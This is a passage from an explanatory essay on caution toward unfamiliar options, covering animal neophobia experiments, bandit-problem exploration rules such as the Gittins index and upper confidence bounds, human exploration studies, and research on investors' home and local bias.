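*Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals*, the abstract of a talk, argues that models of this kind also explain why young animals tend to approach new objects more readily than older ones, because the young have more time left to use what they learn. The evidence on age is mixed. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, reports that ravens and carrion crows become more neophobic as they grow up, as the models predict. But in the ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crow,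 juveniles are more neophobic than adults.

### Selection for pessimism and for optimism

Natural selection can also favour caution when good and bad years affect a whole family line at once. Suppose animals that stay in a familiar habitat leave one surviving descendant each per year. Those that move to a new habitat leave 1.6 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally common. The new habitat has the higher average, 1.05. But numbers multiply from year to year, so one good year and one bad year leave the line at 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its original size. A line that moves will shrink by about 11% a year on average and eventually die out.

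*Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* presents a more general model of this kind, in which the strategy with the least variation has the highest fitness among those with the same average fertility. Organisms should therefore choose as though bad outcomes were likelier than they are. In the habitat example, this depends on relatives having their good and bad years at the same time. If they were scattered over many places with independent good and bad years, the average would determine fitness and the new habitat would be the better choice. As with poison, the argument would still hold if the animals knew the odds exactly.

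In other models, animals do best by being optimistic. In *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston consider an animal that can't reliably estimate its own risk of dying. They find that it should act as if this risk were lower than the average for its species. For example, say the chance of dying each season is either 10% or 30%, depending on where the animal lives, and both are equally likely. It can expect to live for 10 seasons in the first case and 3.3 in the second, an average of 6.7. This is the lifespan expected with a 15% risk, which is lower than the average risk of 20%. Such optimism can make an animal more careful about strange food, because it has a longer future to lose.

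In the foraging model in *The Glass is Half-Full* (Berger-Tal and Avgar, 2012), animals that could remember where they had found food did better if they overestimated the quality of a new environment than if they judged it accurately, because overestimating it led them to explore. Evolutionary theory therefore predicts caution or boldness depending on whether mistakes are deadly, whether relatives tend to have good or bad luck together, and whether the animal can use what it learns.

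### Fish exposed to danger

Experiments on fish show that a few days of danger can produce neophobia. *Living in a risky world* (Ferrari, McCormick and colleagues, 2015) describes work in which Brown and colleagues exposed fish and amphibian larvae to chemicals from injured members of their own species several times a day for four days. In the wild, these chemicals usually mean that a predator has attacked. The exposed animals then showed fear of any new smell, while those kept in safe conditions showed none.

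Ferrari and colleagues did a similar experiment with whitetail damselfish on the Great Barrier Reef. Young damselfish drift in the open ocean before settling on a reef, and predators eat 60–90% of them as they settle. The researchers caught fish at this stage and added either alarm chemicals or plain seawater to their tanks three times a day for four days. The fish exposed to alarm chemicals developed defences that lasted at least two weeks, and they survived better in 22-hour trials with a predator. When the researchers gave the same treatment to fish that had already spent 10 days in the laboratory, some of the defences never appeared and others faded within a week.

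The survival advantage is good evidence that the defences together were useful, but wariness of new smells was only one of the traits studied. Others included how quickly the fish reacted to a sudden threat and how strongly they preferred to turn left or right. Any of these traits might have helped them escape.

Damselfish can't know before they settle what sort of reef they will reach, but conditions there may stay much the same afterwards, so it makes sense for them to set their level of caution on arrival. Joyce, Demers and colleagues (2016), in *Risk-induced neophobia is constrained by ontogeny in juvenile convict cichlids*, found that timing also limits neophobia in cichlids. Juveniles exposed to danger avoided new things a day later but not three weeks later, and adults given the same treatment showed no neophobia.

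Crane and Ferrari (2017), in *Patterns of predator neophobia*, combined results from many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Neophobia brought on by a treatment was about equally strong across groups of animals and kinds of test, but weaker in juveniles and in animals higher up the food chain. An animal with few predators has less to fear from a strange smell, so the food-chain result fits the unequal-cost model. The result for juveniles is harder to reconcile with the fish that responded only when young, which suggests that the effect of age varies between species.

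Crane and Ferrari also found that, among animals that had received no treatment, neophobia was lower in wild-caught animals than in captive-reared ones. Wild animals may have learned that most new things are harmless. But bold animals are easier to trap than timid ones, so the wild-caught animals may not have been typical of wild animals.

### Differences among birds

The largest comparison of species comes from the ManyBirds Project, a collaboration of 129 researchers from 24 countries. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) tested 1,439 birds from 136 species. Each bird was given familiar food alone in one trial and beside a new object in another. The objects were a third to half the bird's size, partly shiny, and coloured blue, yellow, green and red. They had no eye-like parts, which might have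 suggested a predator.

Species with narrow diets were more neophobic. Miller and colleagues sorted foods into seven categories, and species delayed about 62 seconds less for each additional category in their diet (95% interval 13 to 109). Migratory species delayed about 136 seconds longer than non-migratory ones (95% interval 6 to 275). Miller and colleagues suggest that migrants meet more unfamiliar dangers because they never stay anywhere long enough to learn what is safe. But in a second analysis, migrants were also about 104 seconds slower to eat when there was no object. The object widened that gap by only about 45 seconds, an increase that could be due to chance.

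The result for diet has several possible explanations. Neophobia may keep a species' diet narrow by stopping it from trying other foods, or a narrow diet may make a species neophobic by giving it little experience of variety. Caution may also benefit a specialist, if the few foods it knows well suit it better than most alternatives would. This last explanation matches the earlier calculations, in which caution was beneficial when the default was better than a typical untried option. It applies less directly here, though, because the birds were deciding whether to eat familiar food near a strange object, not strange food.

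Biologists can also fit an evolutionary story to almost any result after the fact. Before their experiment, Miller and colleagues noted that one theory predicts less neophobia in larger birds, because they have fewer predators, while another predicts more, because they live longer and have more to lose. An effect in either direction would have supported one of the theories, but they found no effect of size. They also expected birds to be bolder in groups, where each bird is less likely to be the one a predator catches. The birds were instead more hesitant in groups, and Miller and colleagues suggest that each may have been waiting for another to take the risk. That explanation may be right, but it needs a separate test.

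About 90% of the birds were in captivity, and the project tested only reactions to objects. A species that is wary of objects might be willing to try new foods or places. In *Street smart*, researchers gave wild birds of 12 species three kinds of objects, made from natural items, litter or artificial parts that resembled nothing familiar. The birds, even highly neophobic members of the crow family, approached litter faster in cities than in the countryside. City birds have presumably learned that litter often comes with food, so what an object resembles can matter as much as whether it is new.

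Dorfman and colleagues argue that no object is ever completely new to an animal, because the brain compares each new thing with things the animal already knows. They think neophobia is therefore a mixture of inborn fears and fears learned from bad experiences with similar things, and that it declines when feared things turn out to be harmless. In terms of estimation, the animal has a prior for each class of object and learns it partly from experience.

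### Unknown odds in apes and monkeys

A few experiments have tested primates on something closer to Ellsberg's problem. Hayden, Heilbronner and Platt (2010), in *Ambiguity Aversion in Rhesus Macaques*, trained four monkeys to choose between gambles for juice whose odds they could see on a screen, then occasionally covered part of the display. The monkeys preferred gambles with visible odds, even when choosing them meant getting less juice, and their aversion grew as more of the display was hidden. Rosati and Hare (2011), in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Distinguish between Risk and Ambiguity*, gave apes a choice between a reliable, moderately good food and an option that might contain a better one. Both species chose the uncertain option less often when they didn't know its odds.

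Monkeys and chimpanzees presumably aren't worried about looking foolish, so these results suggest that Heath and Tversky's explanation in terms of blame can't cover every case of ambiguity aversion. But the animals may have thought that the hidden odds were poor. Ellsberg ruled this out for people by offering bets on both red and black from the same urn, and neither primate experiment had an equivalent pair of bets. The monkeys' aversion also declined as they learned how often the covered gambles paid off, as we would expect if they had started with a pessimistic guess and were gradually correcting it.

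Many other primate experiments test risk, not ambiguity. In *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, apes chose a safe reward more often when they hadn't seen which cup hid a better reward. But they could count the cups, so they had enough information to judge the odds. Even attitudes to risk vary widely. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, chimpanzees chose the risky option 65% of the time and bonobos 39%.

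Macaques are known for preferring risky rewards in the laboratory. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, suggest that the tasks produce this preference, because the monkeys make many quick choices for tiny amounts of juice. In support of this, *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task* found that the monkeys preferred safer rewards when they could move around.

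Primates don't always avoid the unknown, either. *Freely foraging macaques value information in ambiguous terrains* cites research in which macaques tended to explore unknown options, and chose to receive information even when it couldn't increase their later rewards. This curiosity is compatible with the earlier results, because an animal that generally dislikes missing information would look for it as well as avoid gambles without it.

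### Evidence that would point to noise

Most of these findings are consistent with an animal that estimates accurately and has a lot to lose. To show that animals correct for noise, an experiment would have to change how reliable their information is while keeping the payoffs and the actual danger constant. If animals do correct for noise, less reliable information should move their judgements closer to what is typical of new things in that environment.

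Suppose, with the same payoffs as before, that an animal smells each new food before deciding whether to eat it. In clear conditions, 90% of poisonous foods and 20% of safe ones smell bad. In poor conditions, only 30% of poisonous foods smell bad, and still 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a food is poisonous is then as follows, and the animal should eat if it is below about 2%:

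| New foods that are poisonous | Smell of this food | Clear conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | good | 0.7%, eat | 4.4%, refuse |
| 5% | bad | 19%, refuse | 7.3%, refuse |
| 1% | good | 0.1%, eat | 0.9%, eat |
| 1% | bad | 4.3%, refuse | 1.5%, eat |

Worse information should make an animal refuse food that smells good where poison is fairly common, and eat food that smells bad where poison is rare. A general fear of the unknown also predicts the first change, but not the second. The best evidence for distinguishing the two explanations would therefore be animals becoming more willing to eat bad-smelling food when their senses became less reliable.

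Existing experiments have mostly looked at dangerous environments. Demers, Chivers and colleagues (2020), in *Unpredictable risk enhances induced neophobia in northern red-bellied dace*, found that dace became more neophobic when danger was unpredictable. Feyten, Ramnarine and Brown (2023), in *Microhabitat conditions drive uncertainty of risk and shape neophobic responses*, found that neophobia in wild Trinidadian guppies varied with conditions that can make predators harder to detect, such as water speed and the complexity of their surroundings. A correction for noise would predict both results. But fast water may also make guppies easier to catch, and both guppy populations faced a high risk of predation. Repeating the experiment in streams with few predators would show whether poor information ever makes guppies less cautious.

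## What an agent loses by never trying unfamiliar options

In most of the calculations so far, an agent chooses only once, but many real choices recur. Someone who tries a new restaurant risks one bad meal, but can go back for years if they like it. An unfamiliar option can therefore be worth trying even when it is probably worse than the familiar one, and an agent that always penalizes unfamiliar options may miss a good one for the rest of its life.

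### Repeated choice

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler can play any of several machines, doesn't know how often each one pays, and learns about a machine only by playing it. The gambler can exploit by playing the machine that looks best, or explore by playing another to learn more about it. Sherratt's predator faced the same choice with unfamiliar insects.

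Suppose option A pays 1 point with probability 0.6. Option B also pays 1 point, with a fixed probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If B has paid $s$ times in $n$ tries, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it pays next time as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is 1/2 before any tries, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. An agent with two rounds to play can start with B, stay with it after a success and move to A after a failure. On average it gets

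$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6=1.13,$$

which is less than the 1.2 it would get from playing A twice. With more rounds, the information is useful for longer:

| Rounds | Always play A | Start with B, then choose the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With four rounds, the agent should start with B, even though B is the worse bet in the first round. Over a very long series, an agent that finds out how good B is and keeps the better option averages 0.68 points per round, compared with 0.6 for an agent that never tries B.

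How soon exploring becomes worthwhile depends on how much the unknown option's success rate could vary. Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Shunning uncertainty*, give the example of an option that succeeds 60% of the time and another that is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 20%. The second succeeds 55% of the time on average, so it is worse for a single choice. With two choices, trying the second option first and switching if it fails yields 1.245 successes on average, compared with 1.2 from choosing the first option twice.

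### Exploration bonuses

Working backwards from the last round, as in the table, becomes impractical with many options and many rounds. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes the best policy as computationally intractable in most cases. But the statistician John Gittins found a shortcut for problems in which the agent discounts future payoffs at a constant rate and an option's prospects change only when the agent plays it.

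The shortcut gives each option a score, the Gittins index. The index is the guaranteed payment per round at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payment forever, starting now, and first playing the option for a while, with the freedom to switch to the payment at any time. Gittins proved that always playing the option with the highest index is optimal.

If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, option B has an index of 0.70 before any tries. This is its expected payoff of 0.5 plus an exploration bonus of 0.20 for what the agent might learn. If the first try succeeds, the index rises to 0.80. If it fails, the index falls to 0.50 and the agent should go back to A, which has an index of 0.6. A more patient agent, for which each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, should give an untried B an index of 0.87.

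Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a simpler rule that needs no prior. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound,

$$\bar x_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the average payoff of option $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of rounds played. Ellsberg's rule subtracted something for ignorance, and this one adds something. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one option has paid 60% of the time in 900 tries and another has paid 40% of the time in 100 tries. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.77, so the agent tries the second one again.

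Researchers judge such rules by their regret, which is the number of points an agent loses compared with always playing the best option. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of their rule after $n$ rounds is at most

$$8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{\Delta_i}+\left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$'s average payoff falls below the best one. With two options that pay 60% and 50% of the time, this comes to about 1,100 points after a million rounds. An agent that settled on the worse option at the start would lose 100,000. Lai and Robbins had already shown that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so no rule can do fundamentally better.

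An agent that adds a bonus still has to deal with the optimizer's curse, and if it has a prior, it should shrink its estimates first. In the running example, a rival to a default worth 60 needed an estimate of 82.5 for a single choice. Now suppose the agent will choose several times, one trial reveals the rival's true value, and the agent can always go back to the default. The trial is worth making if

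$$60-\hat\mu\;<\;(N-1)\times E\big[\max(\mu-60,\,0)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of choices, $\hat\mu$ is the rival's corrected estimate and $\mu$ is its true value. The left side is the expected loss on the first choice, and the right side is the expected gain on all the later ones.

| Number of choices | Estimate the rival needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 75 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 10 | 58 |
| 100 | 36 |

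An agent that will choose ten times should first try a rival whose estimate is slightly lower than the known value of its default, because it can drop a bad option after one round and keep a good one for the rest. The estimate is just as noisy as it would be for a single choice, and the agent should still shrink it. But the agent should require a rival to beat a good default by a large margin only when it can't revisit the choice.

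### Why pessimism lasts longer than optimism

An agent that overrates an option will probably try it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates one may never try it, and so never learn that it was wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They showed that it biases learning against risky and novel alternatives, so people or organisations can look risk-averse or resistant to change when they are only repeating what has worked.

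The effect can be large. Suppose an agent tries option B once, stays with it while its estimated chance of paying is at least 0.6, and returns to A for good if the estimate falls below that. If B really pays 40% of the time, the agent will eventually give it up, after a little over two tries on average. If B pays 80% of the time, the agent still has a 46% chance of giving it up. When it does, it usually does so in the first two rounds, when a single bad result is enough to send it back to A.

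*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, by Denrell, proves that the bias remains even when an agent tries a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Denrell also finds that most Bayesian learners underestimate the value of an option.

A Bayesian with the right prior isn't too pessimistic on average. Among all the versions of option B that fail on the first try, the average chance of paying really is 1/3, so an agent with only a few rounds left is right to give up on B. But 16% of those abandoned options are better than A, and the agent never learns which ones.

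Denrell and March found that agents choose risky and new options more often when they learn slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, because they don't drop an option as quickly after a bad start. But they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Lasting caution in a fully rational agent

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, studied how a perfectly rational agent would choose repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that turns out either better or worse, with unknown odds. De Lara's example is a traveller who can take a long detour or a short cut through grass that may hide a snake. The traveller learns about the grass only by walking through it. The agent uses Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff, with no aversion to risk or ambiguity.

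This agent switches at most once. If it starts with the risky option, it keeps choosing it after every good result. It can switch to the safe option only right after a bad result, and it never switches back, because it learns nothing from the safe option that could change its mind. To an observer, this looks like a strong status quo bias.

The agent can also end up with a belief that is too pessimistic. Write $G$ and $B$ for the good and bad payoffs of the risky option and $A$ for the safe payoff. The risky option is better whenever the true chance of a bad result is below

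$$p_c=\frac{G-A}{G-B}.$$

In the example of options A and B, $p_c$ is (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0), or 0.4. De Lara proves that whenever the agent stops trying the risky option, its estimate of the chance of a bad result is at least $p_c$. So if it stops when the risky option is better, it must have overestimated that chance. The probability of stopping by mistake in this way falls towards zero as bad results become rarer.

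The theorem shows that lasting caution can be a side effect of good decisions, but it is a limited defence of cautious habits. De Lara's agent takes the risky option whenever its expected payoff is higher, and sometimes when it is lower, because of what it might learn. It is therefore bolder at the start than an agent that considers only the next round, and it avoids the risky option from the outset only if its prior is pessimistic enough. The status quo effect disappears if the agent can see the payoff it would have received from the risky option. The proof also assumes that the odds never change, so an agent with reason to think they have improved should try the risky option again.

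De Lara's comparison with experiments is less convincing than the theorem. In one problem from a study by Barron and Erev, people could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points, but De Lara counts it as the better one and notes that 60% of people chose it.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Ambiguity aversion makes an agent more likely to get stuck with a worse option. Suppose an agent has played A for years and knows that it pays 60% of the time. It thinks B's chance of paying could be anything from 30% to 95%. If it treated all these values as equally likely, it would expect B to pay 62.5% of the time and would choose B even with only one round left to play. Under the maxmin rule, it values B at the worst case, 30%, and stays with A. It learns nothing about B while playing A, so it can't discover its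 mistake even if B really pays 80% of the time.

In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs, although the beliefs may be wrong about options that nobody tries. In 2015, Battigalli and colleagues extended the idea to people who are averse to ambiguity. A person who has chosen the same action for a long time knows what results to expect from it, so aversion to ambiguity makes only the alternatives less attractive.

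Pozzi's *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* examines what happens when people begin to doubt what they thought they knew. The agent in the example would have switched if it had been sure that B paid at least 65% of the time, but the possibility that B pays only 30% of the time is enough to stop it. Pozzi finds that players who perceive more uncertainty are more likely to stay with past behaviour and do objectively worse as a result, even when their ambiguity aversion is mild. In an application to contracts, this reluctance to change can shut down a market and leave it with a chronic shortage of workers or investment.

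The players in this model ignore future payoffs, which Pozzi justifies by assuming that they almost never meet the same opponent twice. But a player who learns how strangers usually behave can use that knowledge with the next stranger, so ignoring future payoffs removes the main reason to experiment. Pozzi does cite later work by Battigalli and colleagues in which agents who are more averse to uncertainty tend to stop experimenting after a few repetitions.

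### How much people explore

In 2014, Wilson and colleagues published the horizon task, an experiment testing whether people explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. Thirty-one students played 320 short games with two slot machines, each paying points that varied around its own fixed average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, which in half the games were three on one machine and one on the other. Players then chose freely, either once or six times.

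In most experiments of this kind, people play the machines they like, so they end up knowing most about those machines. An experimenter then can't tell whether a player who picks a different one wants information or has made a mistake. The dictated plays in the horizon task let the experimenter distinguish the two from the player's first free choice.

In the longer games, players picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Of the 30 players analysed, 25 valued information more in the longer games than in the shorter ones. The bonus they gave to information was somewhat larger than optimal. They also chose more randomly in the longer games, which is a cruder way to explore.

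Seeking information seems to be a separate process from choosing at random. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, used magnetic pulses to inhibit a region at the front of the brain while people did the task. The information bonus in the longer games fell by about 5 points, but the randomness of people's choices didn't change.

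People sometimes choose the more familiar option even when exploring. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants learning about a simulated environment generally examined the option they knew less about. When they were very uncertain about both options, they chose the better-known one instead, which sped up their decisions without impairing their learning.

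Trautmann and Zeckhauser found much less willingness to explore. They gave students a choice between a bag with five red and five black chips and a bag of ten chips that the student had filled blindfolded from a box of 50 red and 50 black. Students bet twice on the colour of a chip drawn from the bag they had chosen, with the first chip replaced in between, and won €10 for each correct guess. With the unknown bag, they should bet the second time on whichever colour came up first. The second draw has a 1/10 chance of being the same chip again, and otherwise it is almost equally likely to be either colour:

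$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{49}{99}=54.5\%$$

This made the unknown bag worth €10.45, compared with €10 for the known one. In another version, both bags held four chips, so a single draw revealed more and the unknown bag was worth €11.20.

| Task | Students | Chose the unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| One bet, ten chips | 31 | 23% |
| Two bets, ten chips | 33 | 39% |
| Two bets, four chips | 35 | 29% |

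Most students turned down the unknown bag, even though it was the better choice, and making the information more useful didn't persuade more of them to choose it. Of the 23 who chose it for two bets, nine then bet against what they had learned, by switching colour after a correct guess or keeping the same colour after a wrong one.

In another experiment, 47 students had to draw a chip from the unknown bag before choosing between the bags for a single bet. Thirty-five said the colour they had drawn was probably in the majority, but 23 of those 35 still chose the known bag. Some explained that they had seen only one red chip in the unknown bag but could be sure of five in the known one. This reasoning is close to the maxmin rule, because it counts each unseen chip as the wrong colour.

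Trautmann and Zeckhauser conclude that people are largely blind to opportunities to learn. The choices in the table are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a dislike of ambiguity could outweigh the small gains from learning. L'Haridon and colleagues found that students in 30 countries would give up an average of 8.3 percentage points of their chance of winning to get known odds. For two €10 bets, that is €1.66 (0.083 × €20), more than the information was worth in either version.

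Two of Trautmann and Zeckhauser's other results also suggest that failing to foresee the benefits of learning isn't the whole explanation. In one, students got a prize only if they won two bets on the same colour, and they could learn nothing between the bets. The unknown bag gave them a 27.2% chance of the prize and the known bag 25%, but only 12 of 32 chose the unknown bag. In the other, 43 students said how much prize money they would give up to see a draw before betting, and on average they offered more than it was worth. Trautmann and Zeckhauser caution that some may not have understood the procedure.

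There is stronger evidence that people have trouble with learning itself. When the unknown bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, so that a single draw would reveal its contents, 75% of students chose it. The same students then did the two-bet task with four chips, where a draw would give only partial information, and 31% chose the unknown bag. Of the 24 who had chosen the unknown bag in the first task, 15 switched to the known bag in the second.

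The horizon task may have produced more exploration because players had hundreds of games in which to see that it helped. They could also change machines after every free choice, while Trautmann and Zeckhauser's students had to commit to one bag. Everyday life is often more like the students' situation. People choose a career or a medical treatment only a few times, and they rarely see how the alternative would have turned out.

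### When exploring is a mistake

The exploration bonus depends on the agent surviving its mistakes. Suppose the game ends as soon as option B fails. With four rounds, an agent that starts with B gets about 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.4 from always playing A. With 100 rounds, it gets about 30 points, compared with 60. A longer game made B more worth trying when a failure lost only one round, but here it gives the agent more reason to avoid B, because a failure loses all the remaining rounds. Sometimes the agent can avoid this danger by trying a small amount first, as an animal does when it takes a cautious bite of a new food.

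With a single choice, the bonus is zero because the agent will never use what it learns. The same is true of the last choice in a series, and nearly true when the options change so quickly that old results barely help predict new ones. In these cases, the earlier argument for shrinkage, and for a penalty where shrinkage isn't practical, applies in full.

The agent also gains nothing by exploring if it can't see the result. Someone who takes a vitamin for decades to prevent a rare disease won't learn much about whether it works from staying healthy. If the agent never found out whether option B had earned points, each round with B would lose 0.1 points on average and teach it nothing. An agent that can watch others try an option doesn't need the bonus either, since it gets the information without taking the risk. An agent that has to choose using only a fixed record can't rely on later experience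 to correct its optimism.

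## Home bias and whether investors know more about familiar assets

An investor who favours familiar shares may know more about them, or may simply feel more comfortable owning them. If the investor knows more, the familiar shares they choose should earn higher risk-adjusted returns than the unfamiliar ones they choose. Otherwise, the familiar shares should earn no more, and the investor is less diversified without a higher return to make up for it.

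If caution about unfamiliar shares is a sound response to noisy estimates, investors should also earn higher returns on familiar shares, because they can pick out the good ones more reliably when their estimates are less noisy.

The extra return also has to be large enough to make up for the lost diversification. French and Poterba found that the returns of six large national markets had an average correlation of about 0.5 between 1975 and 1989. If each market's returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, splitting money equally among the six reduces it to about 15%. At the level of risk aversion French and Poterba assume, this reduction in risk is worth 2.5 percentage points of return a year, so an investor who keeps everything at home would need information that raises returns by at least that much.

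### How much investors keep at home

French and Poterba estimated investors' holdings at the end of 1989. The third column below shows each home market's share of the six markets combined. The last column shows how much higher a return investors would have to expect from their home market to choose those holdings than to hold all six markets in proportion to size.

| Investors | Shares held at home | Home market's size | Extra home return needed |
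|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94% | 48% | 0.9 points |
| Japan | 98% | 27% | 2.5 points |
| United Kingdom | 82% | 14% | 4.4 points |

Cross-border investment was already growing by then. British pension funds had 6% of their assets in foreign shares in 1979 and 21% a decade later, after the government relaxed its controls on moving money abroad.

The American figure of 0.9 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Even with 60 years of data, the average return on American shares has a standard error of 2 points, so an American who wrongly expected this extra return at home might not find out in a lifetime. But this noise doesn't explain why investors in every country would err in favour of their own market.

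Investors' holdings do not always match their expectations. French and Poterba describe a survey from early 1990 in which American portfolio managers expected American shares to fall by 0.3% over the next year and Japanese shares to fall by 9.1%. Japanese managers expected American shares to rise by 12.6% and Japanese shares by 10.8%. They were more optimistic about Japanese shares than the Americans were, but still expected American shares to do better. At the time, Japanese investors held only 2% of their shares abroad.

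### Fund managers near the companies they own

Investors also favour nearby companies within a single country, where foreign currencies and laws can't be the reason. According to a CFA Institute digest of a study by Coval and Moskowitz, American fund managers held companies that were, on average, 160 to 184 kilometres closer than the companies they could have chosen. In *Home Bias at Home*, De Villiers (2000) reports Coval and Moskowitz's estimate that this preference for closeness could explain a third of investors' bias towards domestic companies over foreign ones.

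*The Geography of Investment* (Coval and Moskowitz, 2001) compared the returns on actively managed mutual funds' nearby and more distant holdings from 1975 to 1994. Holdings within about 60 miles did better by 2.67 percentage points a year, according to Chicago Booth's *A Local Information Advantage*, a summary from Moskowitz's university. After adjusting for risk, the local shares that managers avoided did 3 percentage points a year worse than the local shares they held. Comfort does not easily explain this difference, because a manager who bought local companies out of affection would have no particular tendency to avoid the bad ones.

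The advantage was largest for small, old funds that had few holdings and were based far from big cities. Large, young funds in crowded markets had no advantage. Moskowitz suspected that fund managers and company executives in small communities belong to the same social circles. If so, living near a company isn't enough to give an investor an advantage.

In *Has Local Informational Advantage Disappeared?*, Bernile, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied the holdings of American institutions from 1996 to 2008. Until 1999, an institution's holdings in companies based in its own state returned about 1.5 percentage points a year more than its other holdings. After 2000 the difference disappeared. Regulators had just banned companies from giving important news to selected investors first, and the internet was making company reports much easier to find.

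Institutions also reduced their local holdings. The share of a company owned by institutions in its home state, beyond what they owned of a typical company, fell from about 8% to 4%. If comfort had been their only motive, they would have had no reason to sell when the information became less valuable. So much changed in financial markets around 2000, however, that the new rules may not be the cause. Institutions did keep a brief advantage in local trades. By the end of the quarter, the local shares they had bought were 0.21 to 0.34 percentage points ahead of those they had sold, while their distant trades earned nothing extra after costs.

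### The dispute over households

Ivković and Weisbenner (2005), in *Local Does as Local Is*, found that ordinary households have an advantage in local shares too, earning 3.2 percentage points a year more on them than on distant ones. They used a discount broker's records from 1991 to 1996 and counted a company as local if its headquarters were within 250 miles of the household.

In the working-paper version of *Local Does as Local Is*, Ivkovich and Weisbenner (2003) put the difference at 3.7 points. They compared the one-year returns of 24,901 households' portfolios with the proportion of each portfolio held in local companies. Local shares beat distant ones by 1.5 points among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and by 6.1 points among companies outside it. Better information about local companies would produce this pattern, because a neighbour is more likely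 to know something useful about a small company than about one that every analyst follows.

Seasholes and Zhu (2010), in *Individual Investors and Local Bias*, used the same broker's records and found no advantage. They pooled households' local holdings into one portfolio and tracked its returns over time. This guards against counting the same luck thousands of times, which can happen when many neighbours own the same successful company and a researcher treats each household as separate evidence.

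HKUST's *Individual investors and local bias* (2011), a university summary of the research, reports that the local holdings of 43,132 households beat the market by 0.8 percentage points a year, too little to count as evidence of an advantage. The local shares these households bought then did 1.7 points a year worse than those they sold. For local companies outside the S&P 500, where private information should be most useful, the gap was 2.3 points.

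The disagreement may come partly from different benchmarks. Ivković and Weisbenner compared local shares with the distant shares households owned, whereas the figure of 0.8 is relative to the market. In the working paper, the holdings with the worst risk-adjusted returns were shares in distant companies outside the S&P 500. Households may have been about average at choosing local shares and bad at choosing obscure distant ones. The winner's curse could explain that, if the people who most overrate an obscure company are the ones who buy its shares and push up the price. On this reading, familiarity protected households from some mistakes without giving them any special knowledge.

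But that doesn't explain why their local purchases did worse than their local sales. It also doesn't explain why the working paper, which pooled holdings much as Seasholes and Zhu did, still found that local shares outside the S&P 500 did better than distant ones by about 0.26 points a month. Six years is a short record for settling the question. If the gap between local holdings and the market typically varies by 3 points from year to year, a six-year average has a standard error of 1.2 points, and a measured advantage of 0.8 is compatible with a true advantage anywhere from −1.6 to 3.2.

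Later work has mostly supported the sceptics. Seasholes and Zhu (2013), in *Investing in What You Know*, examined 950,000 trades and again found no excess return on local holdings. An earlier draft by Feng and Seasholes (2004) also found no sign that Chinese investors had valuable information, and concluded that familiarity drove their purchases.

Even the full 3.2 points wouldn't justify many of these households' portfolios. The households owned shares in three companies on average, and half owned shares in no more than two. If each share has a standard deviation of 40% a year and any two have a correlation of 0.25, an equal mix of three has a standard deviation of 28%, compared with 20% for a very broad mix. With French and Poterba's level of risk aversion, someone with all their wealth in the three shares would need about 6 extra points of return a year to make up for the added risk. Many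 households had other savings, which would lower that figure.

### Telephone companies and employers

Huberman (2001), in *Familiarity Breeds Investment*, studied a case where the familiar and unfamiliar options were nearly identical. In 1984 the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local services, and seven regional companies took them over. All seven were large and traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so Americans could buy shares in any of them equally easily. By late 1996, the local company had more shareholders than any of the other six in all of the 48 places studied (47 states and Washington, D.C.) except Montana. About two in seven accounts were with the local company, rather than the expected one in seven, and these accounts averaged $13,817, compared with about $9,600 for the others.

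Diversification would suggest that customers of a regional telephone company favor shares in companies elsewhere. The telephone company tends to do badly when the region does badly, which is also when its customers are most likely to lose their jobs.

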